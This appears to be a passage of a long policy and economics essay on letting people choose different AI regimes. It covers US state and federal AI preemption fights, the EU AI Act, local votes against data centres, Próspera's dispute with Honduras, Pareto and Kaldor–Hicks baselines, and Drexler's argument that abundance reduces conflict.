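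| Stratified utopia | Space, by distance from Earth | People who would agree on reflection, mostly at death | Nothing specified | Not specified | The firewalls and the division last |
| ELYSIUM (Roko) | Resources, into one utopia per person | Not specified | Unwanted torture, using a utopia as a weapon | AI systems that check for aggression | Advocates serve their own person without finding ways to harm others |

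## What today's differences in AI law show

Nobody has built any of these worlds, but governments already apply different rules to AI. An American can settle in any of the fifty states, and a European Union (EU) citizen can settle in any of the twenty-seven member countries. Present law is therefore a partial test of jurisdictional pluralism. It can show what a central government does when its member states disagree with it, whether a local rule has much effect on a product delivered over the internet, and who leaves when the rules differ. It shows little about the choice between living with advanced AI and living without it, because no state offers a life without it.

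### American states and the federal government

As of December 2026, the United States still has no federal statute overriding state AI laws, and states are regulating AI themselves. California has enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Several major state laws have imposed safety and accountability duties on developers since January 1, 2026, as Schmidt notes in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the state's AI laws.

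Many of the newer bills are narrow. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that legislators retreated from broad measures, such as holding developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them. Legislators then proposed rules on how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

President Trump wants a single national standard. The main attempts to override state laws so far are these:

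- In 2025, a budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That November, House Republican leaders considered reviving the idea through the annual defence bill, according to Center for American Progress' *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption*.
- On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
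- In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a law that would set a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
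- On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. It holds that federal regulation already displaces a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.
- On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would set national standards for the largest developers on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

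Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the executive order, the recommendations and the FTC's proposal are not statutes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel a state's law. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, expects only a bipartisan compromise can override state laws. Trahan's party, the Democrats, takes control of the House in January 2027, so it will have more say over the terms.

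Federal pressure has nevertheless coincided with weaker state laws. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes two cases. In Tennessee, the White House intervened against a bill on the most capable AI models, and legislators then removed most of its content. In Missouri, a bill on AI liability met resistance because the state might have lost $900 million in broadband money. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the deciding factor, since Colorado's governor already had doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it.

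A central government that pays for its members' broadband can influence their laws even where it cannot overrule them. Nozick and Alexander mostly discuss what the common authority may command. The examples of Tennessee and Missouri suggest that the authority's charter would also have to limit the conditions it can attach to its funding.

The FRONTIER Act divides regulation between the federal government and the states more carefully than the earlier attempts. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and decide what their own agencies buy. This division makes some sense because the way a company tests a model matters to users in every state, whereas a rule on how employers in Denver may use the model mostly affects people in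 Denver.

In November, Trahan called for a "floor", under which state laws would stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. Each kind of federal law would leave the states with different choices:

| Federal law | A state that wants strict rules | A state that wants hardly any rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | May pass them | May do without |
| A ban on state rules, with no federal rules | Cannot pass them | Gets what it wants |
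| A uniform national standard | Cannot go beyond the standard | Must accept the standard |
| A national minimum, or floor | May go beyond the minimum | Must accept the minimum |

Only the arrangement in the first row lets both kinds of state have the rules they want. A floor makes sense if lax rules in one state endanger people in others, but it is hard to defend as neutral between people who want different things. It would also require someone to decide whether a state law is more protective, which may not be obvious if the law is stricter on audits but looser on reporting.

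### One law for twenty-seven countries

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies in every member country. The Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and since August 2025 has placed separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026.

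Europeans can move easily among EU countries, but these have much the same AI rules, so a Pole who thinks the EU's AI Act is too strict gains nothing by moving to Portugal. The bigger differences are between Europe, the United States and China, and moving between them requires a visa and often a new language. Among large jurisdictions, the American states come closest to offering both different rules and easy movement, but the federal government has been trying to end their freedom to differ.

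### Towns that refused data centres

The clearest local choices of 2026 concerned data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and opponents of data centres won 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, a developer now needs voters' approval for any project that would cover more than 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The only result that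 went against this pattern was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of large developments. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio and Bonatesta counts three, perhaps because Bonatesta classes a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

Voters complained mostly about the buildings. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), a Florida organiser says people on their doorsteps kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. Opponents also worry about water, noise and air pollution, and some object that companies put these facilities in Black and poor neighbourhoods. None of the measures restricts the use of AI. Nearly every internet service, including ChatGPT, needs data centres, but residents of a town with a full ban can still use ChatGPT through data centres elsewhere.

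The votes support the case for local control over local harms. Noise and heavy water use mostly affect people near the site, and a town that refuses the site avoids them. This is less true of electricity bills, because towns on the same grid may pay more when a neighbour accepts a data centre. Towns that refuse also rely on other places to accept data centres if they want to keep using AI. If every town refused, the country would have far less AI, although nobody would have voted on that question. Some voters might welcome that result. In a poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, which suggests that for many the objection goes beyond their own town. But a town could not keep AI out by controlling its land, because people there could still use it over the internet.

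### A rule that follows people when they move

Companies usually sell the same AI model nationwide, so a strict state's law can affect what people in other states get. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, objects to this in *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argues that Americans can no longer "vote with their feet" when one state's law applies wherever they go. If California's rules effectively govern a model everywhere, a Californian who dislikes them cannot escape them by moving to Texas, and Texans cannot vote out the Californians who wrote them.

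This would be a serious failure for any system that relies on exit. In the two-town example, families gained by moving to the school they preferred. If West could also have set the rules for East's schools, those families would have had no reason to move.

Frazier would let companies compete over rules as well as products. One might promise strict privacy and another fewer restrictions, and customers would choose. States would support competition and run "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company may sell a new product with lighter penalties for some harms if it shares more information with the government. Frazier also argues that companies learn faster than states, since even a startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents. He adds that legal costs are a heavy burden for small firms, and just updating a privacy policy can cost about a tenth of a startup's monthly budget. Frazier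 admits that this approach requires a competitive market, and that companies may hide a safeguard that works well for the public but hurts the business.

The reply is that unregulated products cross borders too. Suppose the residents of one state vote to forbid chatbots that encourage children to keep secrets from their parents, and a company in a second state offers such a chatbot online. If the first state may not regulate an outside company, its residents live with a choice made in the second state, where they had no vote either. Customers' choices do not solve this, because the people affected are not always customers. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software did not choose it, and the software company's promises to its customers do not cover the applicant.

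Both sides could have what they want if a company can cheaply make different versions of its product. It can turn on an age check or a content filter in one state and leave it off in another, so the first state's law protects its children without restricting anyone else. Rules on how a company trains and tests a model are harder to confine to one state, because building a separate model for each state would be extremely expensive. If everyone gets the same model, residents of either the strict or the permissive state must live with the other group's preference. Tiebout avoids this problem by assuming that no community's choices affect another. Frazier's objection is therefore strongest against rules on development, and quite weak against rules on what companies may sell to a state's residents.

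### How companies respond to a rule

Whether a local rule works also depends on what companies do about it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this as a game between governments and companies. Within one jurisdiction it has four steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, each company decides whether to comply, by adapting its product, or to evade the rule.
3. If a company evades, the regulator either tolerates this or enforces the rule harder, for instance by applying the law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
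4. The company may leave the market altogether.

The game can end with no regulation, compliance, withdrawal, or partial evasion, in which non-compliant products stay on sale. The companies' choice in the second step depends on what they expect in the third.

In a hypothetical example, a company can earn 10 in a country by ignoring the law. If the regulator enforces the law, the company must either leave and earn nothing, or pay a fine of 3 and then comply. The unlawful product does residents 5 worth of harm, so the regulator will enforce the law if enforcement costs less than 5.

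| Cost of complying | Cost of enforcing | What the regulator would do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Enforce | Complies and earns 6 |
| 4 | 8 | Tolerate evasion | Evades and earns 10 |
| 12 | 2 | Enforce | Withdraws and earns 0 |

In the first row, evasion would leave the company with only 3 after it paid the fine and complied. In the second, the company evades because it knows that enforcement isn't worth the expense to the regulator. The same law can therefore work in a country with a strong regulator and fail in a neighboring country with a weak one.

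The last row changes if residents also get 7 worth of benefit from the product. With enforcement, they would lose that benefit and spend 2 to prevent 5 worth of harm. The regulator does better not to enforce the rule, so the company's ability to leave lets it evade the rule safely without leaving. A government that foresees this may not pass the law at all.

Adding more countries gives companies more options, since they can play governments off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results:

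- Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion. This works best when compliance is cheap.
- Governments harmonise their rules through treaties or mutual recognition, often with support from companies that are tired of the differences.
- One large market sets the standard for everyone because companies find it cheaper to make a single product. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple switched to them worldwide. Writers call this the Brussels effect.
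- Countries insist on fully separate systems, as China does with its controls on training data and foreign AI. Companies must make separate products or abandon some markets.

Separate legal systems come closest to jurisdictional pluralism because they preserve real differences, whereas harmonisation and the Brussels effect leave people with the same rules wherever they go. Separate systems are expensive, however, because companies can no longer spread the cost of a model over the whole world. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, presents this as a trade-off between fragmentation and regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit the differences between jurisdictions to avoid rules. People who want their own AI rules may therefore have to accept either some evasion or fewer, more expensive products.

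Lancieri and colleagues expected governments to insist on their own rules for matters such as computing power and training data, and to cooperate on other matters when it benefits them. They thought the United States was moving decisively toward light regulation, citing the proposed ten-year ban on state rules. The ban then failed and the states kept legislating, so a model that treats the United States as a single government leaves out much of what happened. The Brussels effect has also been weaker for AI than for chargers. Meta and Apple delayed some AI products in Europe or kept them out, citing legal uncertainty, instead of adopting European rules everywhere.

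### Companies move more easily than residents

In Tiebout's theory, towns compete for residents, and the competition makes them serve residents well. Companies can often move more easily than families, because a company can change its legal home without any employee moving house, while a family that wants different laws has to find new jobs, new schools and a new home. Until 2022, a company needed the unanimous approval of its shareholders to move its legal home out of Delaware, where many large American firms have theirs. It now needs only a majority. Tesla and SpaceX have since moved to Texas, as Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* recounts, and Dropbox chose Nevada. This matters to Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on companies that have their legal home there.

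When companies can choose among governments, the governments may compete by cutting taxes and loosening rules. Inference Magazine expects AI to intensify this race to the bottom. An AI agent can do its work in any data centre, so a firm that replaces employees with agents has less reason to stay where the employees live. Such firms would look for places with ample computing power, cheap electricity and favourable regulation. They may move slowly, because laboratories need equipment and people with practical experience, and companies still want access to major markets.

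A company that moves its legal home to Nevada changes which corporate law governs it, but it must still obey European product rules if it sells in Europe. This limits the race, because governments with large markets can regulate companies that have moved away. A small country has less leverage over them. Communities can also decline to compete, as the towns did when they turned down data centres and the tax revenue that came with them.

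Competition for companies can still produce the opposite of what Tiebout described. If a government loses more by driving out one large developer than by annoying a hundred thousand residents who will stay anyway, it has a reason to write AI rules that favor the developer. Residents can resist through elections, but their right to leave gives them little leverage if few of them would use it.

### A special zone and its host state

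Some people would rather create a new jurisdiction than choose among existing ones. Próspera, a private city on the Honduran island of Roatán, shows how much such a project depends on the state around it. In 2013 Honduras passed a law allowing special zones that could set their own taxes, commercial rules and courts, though national criminal law still applied. An American company founded Próspera under this law and began to develop it with money from Silicon Valley investors. The company says Honduras promised it fifty years of legal stability.

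The zones were unpopular with Hondurans, many of whom thought the government had given away national territory. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish them, and Congress unanimously repealed the law in April 2022. That December the company brought a claim against Honduras before the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body. The company demanded about 10.7 billion dollars, roughly two-thirds of the country's annual budget. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in August 2024, but this did not end the case already under way. The next month its Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional.

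In June 2026, Próspera was expanding on Roatán and still pursuing the claim, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). Honduras rejoined ICSID on August 16, hoping to attract foreign investment, as El Heraldo reported in *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). Its return did not revive the law behind the zones. In September, Cruz wrote in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) that the zones "remain legally void".

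The company can argue that it relied on a promise when it invested, and that nobody will build a new jurisdiction if the next election can abolish it. Honduran voters can answer that an earlier Congress had no right to bind them for fifty years. A zone for people who reject AI, or for people who want fewer limits on it, would likewise have only the powers its host state granted and could lose them when the government changed. Arbitration offers limited protection because a tribunal can order Honduras to pay the investors who brought the claim, but cannot run the zone or restore its laws. People who had moved to Próspera to live under its rules would have to look for those rules elsewhere.

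## When an arrangement counts as better for everyone

Próspera's investors and its Honduran opponents may both be right that the other side left them worse off, because they measure from different starting points. The same difficulty affects any claim that everyone would gain if people could choose to live with or without advanced AI. Its truth depends on the test for a gain, the *baseline* (the starting point for the comparison), and what it means for a person to be better off.

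### The Pareto and Kaldor–Hicks tests

Write *u*ᵢ(*x*) for how well off person *i* is in situation *x*. Situation *y* is a Pareto improvement on *x* if

*u*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every person *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*y*) > *u*ᵢ(*x*) for at least one person.

The test uses only each person's own ranking of the two situations. It doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which most economists think nobody knows how to do. But a change fails the test if it makes even one person worse off. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* points out that a ban on dumping toxic waste in a lake is not a Pareto improvement, because it harms the factory owner who has been dumping it.

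In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a weaker test. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Economists call such a change a *potential Pareto improvement*, because some way of redistributing what it provides would make it a Pareto improvement. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread, according to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Kaldor thought economists could recommend the repeal and let politicians decide whether to compensate the landowners.

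People who lose from a change may find little comfort in compensation that nobody pays. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, make this complaint about trade policy, where workers have often suffered lasting harm from changes that raised the total. The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. Suppose a town can buy ten hours of AI tutoring or ten hours of human teaching. Ann values an AI hour at 2 and a human hour at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. Under the AI plan, Ann gets one hour and Ben gets nine, for payoffs of 2 and 9. Under the human plan, Ann gets nine hours and Ben gets one, for payoffs of 9 and 2.

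Switching from the AI plan to the human plan passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the town could give Ann two human hours and Ben eight, for payoffs of 2 and 16. But switching back also passes, because splitting the AI hours equally would give them 10 and 5. Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if the reverse change fails the test. Lozada (2021) finds a worse problem with Kaldor's version of the test. A change that raises an economy's total output can pass even if it makes everyone worse off, because the larger total could have been divided better.

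These reversals can happen only when there is more than one good to divide. A world with advanced AI would supply very different goods from a world without it, so any claim that the winners could compensate the losers requires a careful look at which goods they would use to do so.

### One example and three baselines

Imagine three groups of equal size. Enthusiasts want AI to do as much as possible, cautious users want proven systems under strict rules, and abstainers want no advanced AI in their lives. The invented numbers below give the payoff to a typical member of each group. To keep the Kaldor–Hicks test simple, assume that people can transfer these payoffs like money.

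| Situation | Enthusiasts | Cautious users | Abstainers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life today | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Advanced AI banned everywhere | 8 | 9 | 19 | 36 |
| Uncontrolled race to build it | 12 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| One AI policy for everyone | 18 | 12 | 5 | 35 |
| Separate jurisdictions | 16 | 13 | 10 | 39 |

The first three rows are possible baselines, and the last two are the arrangements under consideration. Abstainers prefer a worldwide ban to an AI-free jurisdiction of their own, perhaps because even there they would still worry about accidents across the border. Enthusiasts do slightly better under one policy than under separate jurisdictions, because everyone else's data and business make their AI more useful.

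| Baseline | One AI policy for everyone | Separate jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Life today | Passes Kaldor–Hicks only | Pareto improvement |
| Ban everywhere | Fails both tests | Passes Kaldor–Hicks only |
| Uncontrolled race | Pareto improvement | Pareto improvement |

Separate jurisdictions give enthusiasts 6 more than they have today, cautious users 3 more, and abstainers the same. Abstainers get 9 less than they would under a ban, but the other two groups together get 12 more and could make up the loss. Every group does better under the single policy than in the race, even the abstainers, whose payoff under that policy is half of today's.

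Each group therefore has a selfish reason to favour a different baseline. If an arrangement must leave a group no worse off than its baseline, enthusiasts do best by insisting on the race, which guarantees them 12. Cautious users do best with life today, which guarantees them 10, and abstainers with the ban, which guarantees them 19. These demands add up to 41, but separate jurisdictions produce only 39. If the groups agreed on any one of these baselines, they could divide the 39 so that everyone gained, but no division would satisfy all three if each insisted on its own.

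The baseline of life today also changes over time. Suppose governments adopt the single policy first, and people propose separate jurisdictions ten years later. Enthusiasts would then lose 2 each from the change, so it would no longer be a Pareto improvement. Whoever acts first, like the factory owner by the lake, sets the baseline for judging later changes.

### What each side can say for its baseline

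People who use *life today* as the baseline can say that they know what it is like and never agreed to give it up. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* rests partly on the idea that whoever ends the human era for everyone should at least let each person carry on without AI. The corresponding view in philosophy is that you harm people if you leave them worse off than before.

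The usual objection to comparing people's situation with their past is that things may have been getting worse anyway. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, imagines a doctor whose treatment slows a patient's steadily progressing disease. The patient ends up worse off than before but better off than without the treatment, so the doctor has clearly helped. Few philosophers defend the simple comparison with the past, but Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that it survives such counterexamples and is more plausible than comparing with what would otherwise have happened.

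Enthusiasts can argue that everyone alive is in the patient's position. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,000 with it if all goes well. If failure means immediate death, going ahead raises that person's life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 96 percent, since 4 percent of 1,000 is 40. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who hopes for a cure for ageing might see life today as a poor baseline. The calculation counts only years of life, and only for people who already exist. Many of those people would give up many years of their own lives to make sure that their grandchildren have a world to live in.

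People who agree to use life today as the baseline may still disagree about what they should be guaranteed. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of those who build it. They compare two targets for a tax on the builders that supports the replaceable workers: keeping those workers' consumption at its old level, or preserving their old share of the economy. In a simple version of the model, the two groups are equally large, equally important to production and start on the same wage, and only the builders can make AI. When AI becomes four times as productive, the first target requires a 25 percent tax on the builders' wages and the second a 37.5 percent tax. When it becomes a hundred times as productive, the required taxes are 9 percent and 49.5 percent. So with very productive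 AI, a small tax can preserve the workers' consumption, but the tax needed to preserve their share keeps rising.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) measures each policy against a world in which AI spreads and governments do nothing, rather than against life before AI. A worker could gain from a policy by that measure and still be poorer than today.

The *ban* is a natural baseline for people who think humanity could decide not to build superintelligence. Immerman's view of harm gives them some support. He holds that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. If all AI developers did nothing, the result would be much like a world with a ban. But if a single developer did nothing, its rivals would probably carry on, and the result would be much like the race. A company and its critics can therefore both apply Immerman's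 view and still disagree, because the critics are judging the whole industry.

A ban also has to be enforced against people who want to build AI, so it differs from everyone doing nothing. Using it as the baseline assumes that abstainers already have a veto over what enthusiasts do, and that enthusiasts must compensate them for giving it up. Some of the 9 that abstainers lose in the example might also be mere dislike of how other people live, and it is debatable whether such meddlesome preferences should count.

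AI companies often use the existing race as their baseline. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that their leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but say that they can't stop its development and can at least race more safely than their competitors. So8res is unsure whether that could justify building it, but thinks anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances. Companies that could change them and don't are partly responsible for the race.

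Another of Immerman's cases shows the problem with such a low baseline. A man who has taken anger-management classes chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered. The choking obviously harms the victim, even though he is better off than he would have been without the classes. Immerman concludes that a baseline should be neutral, neither a harm nor a benefit in itself. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) similarly rejects both the outcome of non-cooperation and the outcome of each side's threats as starting points for bargaining, because parties should not be able to gain by making others worse off. On his view, enthusiasts could not use the danger they impose on abstainers to bargain for better terms.

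But the race may still be the best guide to which agreements are possible. In *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach (2013) argue that a climate treaty should leave every state that joins better off, since otherwise states will not join, and that this rules out nearly all the major proposals. They ask commentators to stop using climate treaties to right past wrongs. A government that expects to win a race to superintelligence would likewise refuse a treaty that gave it less than it expected from racing. But the same reasoning would let a government improve its terms by racing harder. Comparing an agreement with the race helps predict who will sign, but it does not show that the terms are fair. In the example, enthusiasts could offer abstainers 3 instead of 2 and describe it as a gain for everyone.

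### Better off in what sense, and for whom

The numbers in the example could stand for several things. Suppose a woman moves to an AI-free jurisdiction and dies there at sixty of a cancer that AI-designed drugs would have cured elsewhere. If better off means more *welfare*, such as health, happiness and length of life, she was probably worse off for moving. If it means *preference satisfaction*, she may have been better off, because she wanted that life even at the risk of an early death. She also *consented* to the risk if she knew about it and had a reasonable alternative. Someone whose children secretly moved her to a hospital full of AI might gain welfare even though she neither wanted nor agreed to the move.

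Welfare is an awkward standard for separate jurisdictions because it could justify overruling people who choose to live without AI. Preferences fit the idea better but are less reliable than they seem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, partly because people hold values they cannot weigh on a common scale and construct many of their preferences as they go along. Someone may be unable to say whether a longer life with AI is better than a shorter one without it, or whether the two are equally good. The Pareto test gives no answer for that person. Someone else may come to prefer life with AI only after the AI has changed what they want.

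Consent avoids some of these problems, since a person can agree to an arrangement without ranking every possible life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains that social contract theorists consider a rule justified if everyone would agree to it based on their own reasoning. But consent also requires a fair baseline, because what people agree to depends on their alternatives. An abstainer who accepts a small reservation because the alternative is an uncontrolled race has agreed in roughly the way that a mugging victim agrees to hand over a wallet.

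The result also depends on whether the test applies to groups or to individuals. Under separate jurisdictions, nine of ten abstainers might get 11 while the tenth, who needs a drug that only AI can make, gets 1. The group's average is still 10, the same as today, but the tenth member is much worse off. Posner and Weisbach's principle has the same problem, since a treaty can benefit a state while harming some of its citizens.

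The Pareto test would block almost any change, though, if it were applied strictly to individuals. If each of 8 billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ending up worse off, the chance that nobody would be worse off is about 0.03 percent. One response is to ask whether each person can expect, before the change, to gain from it, but this raises new problems when people disagree about the probabilities. Another is to accept changes that are better for nearly everyone.

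### Drexler's argument from abundance

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could make people so rich that these disputes would matter less. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) describes futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer, and he thinks the prospect of enormous growth could persuade rivals to cooperate on reaching one. His 2024 article of the same name describes such outcomes as ones where almost everyone is better off than now and almost no one is worse off.

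Drexler starts with two parties who each hold half of a fixed resource, so one can gain only if the other loses. Growth lets both gain, but if the total grows by only half, each still has a strong reason to try to take most of it. Drexler then assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, so that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If the total grows a thousandfold, a fair share already provides most of the possible gain, and trying to take more risks a conflict that could destroy that gain.

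The arithmetic is simple. Let the resource be 1 at the start, so that each party has 0.5. If the total grows by a factor *g* and a party gets a share *s*, its gain in welfare is

ln(*sg*) − ln(0.5) = ln(2*sg*).

Suppose a party can accept an equal share or try to grab 90 percent, and a failed grab leaves it where it started, with a gain of 0. If the chance of failure is *p*, grabbing has the higher expected gain when (1 − *p*) times the gain from 90 percent is greater than the gain from an equal share.

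| Growth factor | Gain from an equal share | Gain from 90% | Gain from 10% | Grabbing pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 8% |

With modest growth, a grab is worth trying even if it will probably fail, and the victim ends up worse off than at the start. With thousandfold growth, even a 10 percent share is 200 times what a party started with, and a grab makes sense only if it is very likely to succeed. If failure meant a war that left the grabber with a tenth of its original holdings, the limit would fall from 8 percent to about 6. (The formula breaks down if failure leaves nothing at all, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No risk of total ruin would then be worth taking, which would rule out building superintelligence in the first place.)

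However, the advantage of the larger share is 0.59 in both rows, because ln(0.9) − ln(0.5) is the same however large the total becomes. Growth discourages grabbing only because the grabber has more to lose if the attempt fails. A country or company that was sure of success, perhaps because it alone had superintelligence, would have as much reason to take 90 percent as before.

Drexler replies that the logarithm misdescribes how people would see the choice. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be far more eager to double that income than to get $200 million instead of $100 million, though the formula gives both the same value. To people today, the second $100 million looks like a detail. This is plausible, but, as Drexler acknowledges, it requires them to decide everything in one step, before the growth happens. If the parties wait until they are rich, another doubling may look as attractive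 to them as it does to anyone else.

The numbers also change if growth comes in stages. Ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024, slightly more than in the table. At each doubling, an equal share yields 0.69 and a 90 percent share yields 1.28, so a party that considered only that step would try to grab the larger share whenever the chance of failure was below 46 percent. The argument is therefore strongest as a reason to agree on a division early. Drexler wants people to draft such agreements in unofficial talks, so that governments have them ready when AI progress discredits their old assumptions.

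### People who always want more, and people who want to be ahead

For some people, extra resources do not become less valuable as they get richer. Someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible may value the billionth galaxy as much as the first. If welfare rises in proportion to resources, thousandfold growth yields 499.5 from an equal share and 899.5 from 90 percent. Trying to grab the larger share is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 44 percent, and further growth hardly lowers that limit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a harder case, "locust-like" values, which are a drive for growth and power for their own sake and might outcompete better values. Abundance would give people with such values no reason to stop, but they might still gain from a deal with people whose wants are modest, as in the stratified utopia.

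Status is another problem, because one person can rise only if another falls. Suppose people care equally about the logarithm of what they own and the logarithm of the ratio between their holdings and the other party's. Someone who successfully grabs a 90 percent share has nine times as much as the other party, which adds ln(9), or 2.20, to the gain. The table compares the highest chances of failure at which a grab is still worth attempting.

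| What a party cares about | Growth by 1.5 | Growth by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own resources, with logarithmic welfare | 59% | 8% |
| Its own resources, with proportional welfare | 71% | 44% |
| Its own resources and its relative position, both logarithmic | 87% | 29% |

If relative position mattered about two and a half times as much as absolute resources, a party left with 10 percent would feel worse off than at the start even after thousandfold growth.

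Drexler would address the problem of status by keeping everyone's rank the same. Billionaires would build starships, while the world's poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. This could satisfy people who want to keep their place, but it offers less to those who hoped to rise, or to a surgeon whose standing depends on a skill that machines would make worthless. Separate jurisdictions might help the surgeon, who could remain respected in a place where humans still perform surgery, as long as neighbours' opinions mattered more than outsiders'. Drexler admits that the wish for power over others remains a problem.

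Abstainers pose a different difficulty because more resources are not mainly what they want. A thousandfold expansion could easily fund an AI-free jurisdiction and its defences, but it could not give them a world in which nobody had built superintelligence, which the abstainers in the example value at 19. Drexler defines his goal by comparison with the present, but he adds in a footnote that whether any realistic future is preferable overall to the past or present is "in practice a moot point", because he expects deep disruption whatever happens. Abstainers who think a ban is still possible would not accept that, and disruption is the main thing they want to avoid.

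## When groups accept a deal because they expect different futures

Drexler wants rivals to agree on a division before anyone knows how AI will turn out. Agreement may be easier at that stage, partly because each side may think the other has misjudged the future, which is a bad reason to accept the terms.

Suppose cautious people sell enthusiasts a claim for 50 that pays 100 if the AI economy succeeds and nothing if it fails. The cautious people put the chance of success at 20 percent, so they expect to pay out 20 and gain 30. The enthusiasts put it at 90 percent, so they expect to receive 90 and gain 40.

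But the sale produces nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, the buyers' expected gain is 100*p* − 50 and the sellers' is 50 − 100*p*, which add up to zero for any single value of *p*. The two sides together expect to gain 70 because their forecasts differ, and that total is 100 times the gap between them. A wider gap would make the sale look even better, although it would only mean that at least one forecast was further from the truth.

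### Agreement for contradictory reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. The main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbour that is modernising fast. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects the bridge to end the old way of life. The other group loves the old way of life and wants the bridge because it expects only a little extra convenience. At least one group is wrong about what the bridge will do.

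In the formal version, a plan leads to outcome *c* if some event happens and to outcome *d* if it doesn't. The alternative plan does the reverse. For someone who gives the event probability *P* and values the outcomes at *U*(*c*) and *U*(*d*), the expected advantage of the first plan is

(2*P* − 1) × (*U*(*c*) − *U*(*d*)).

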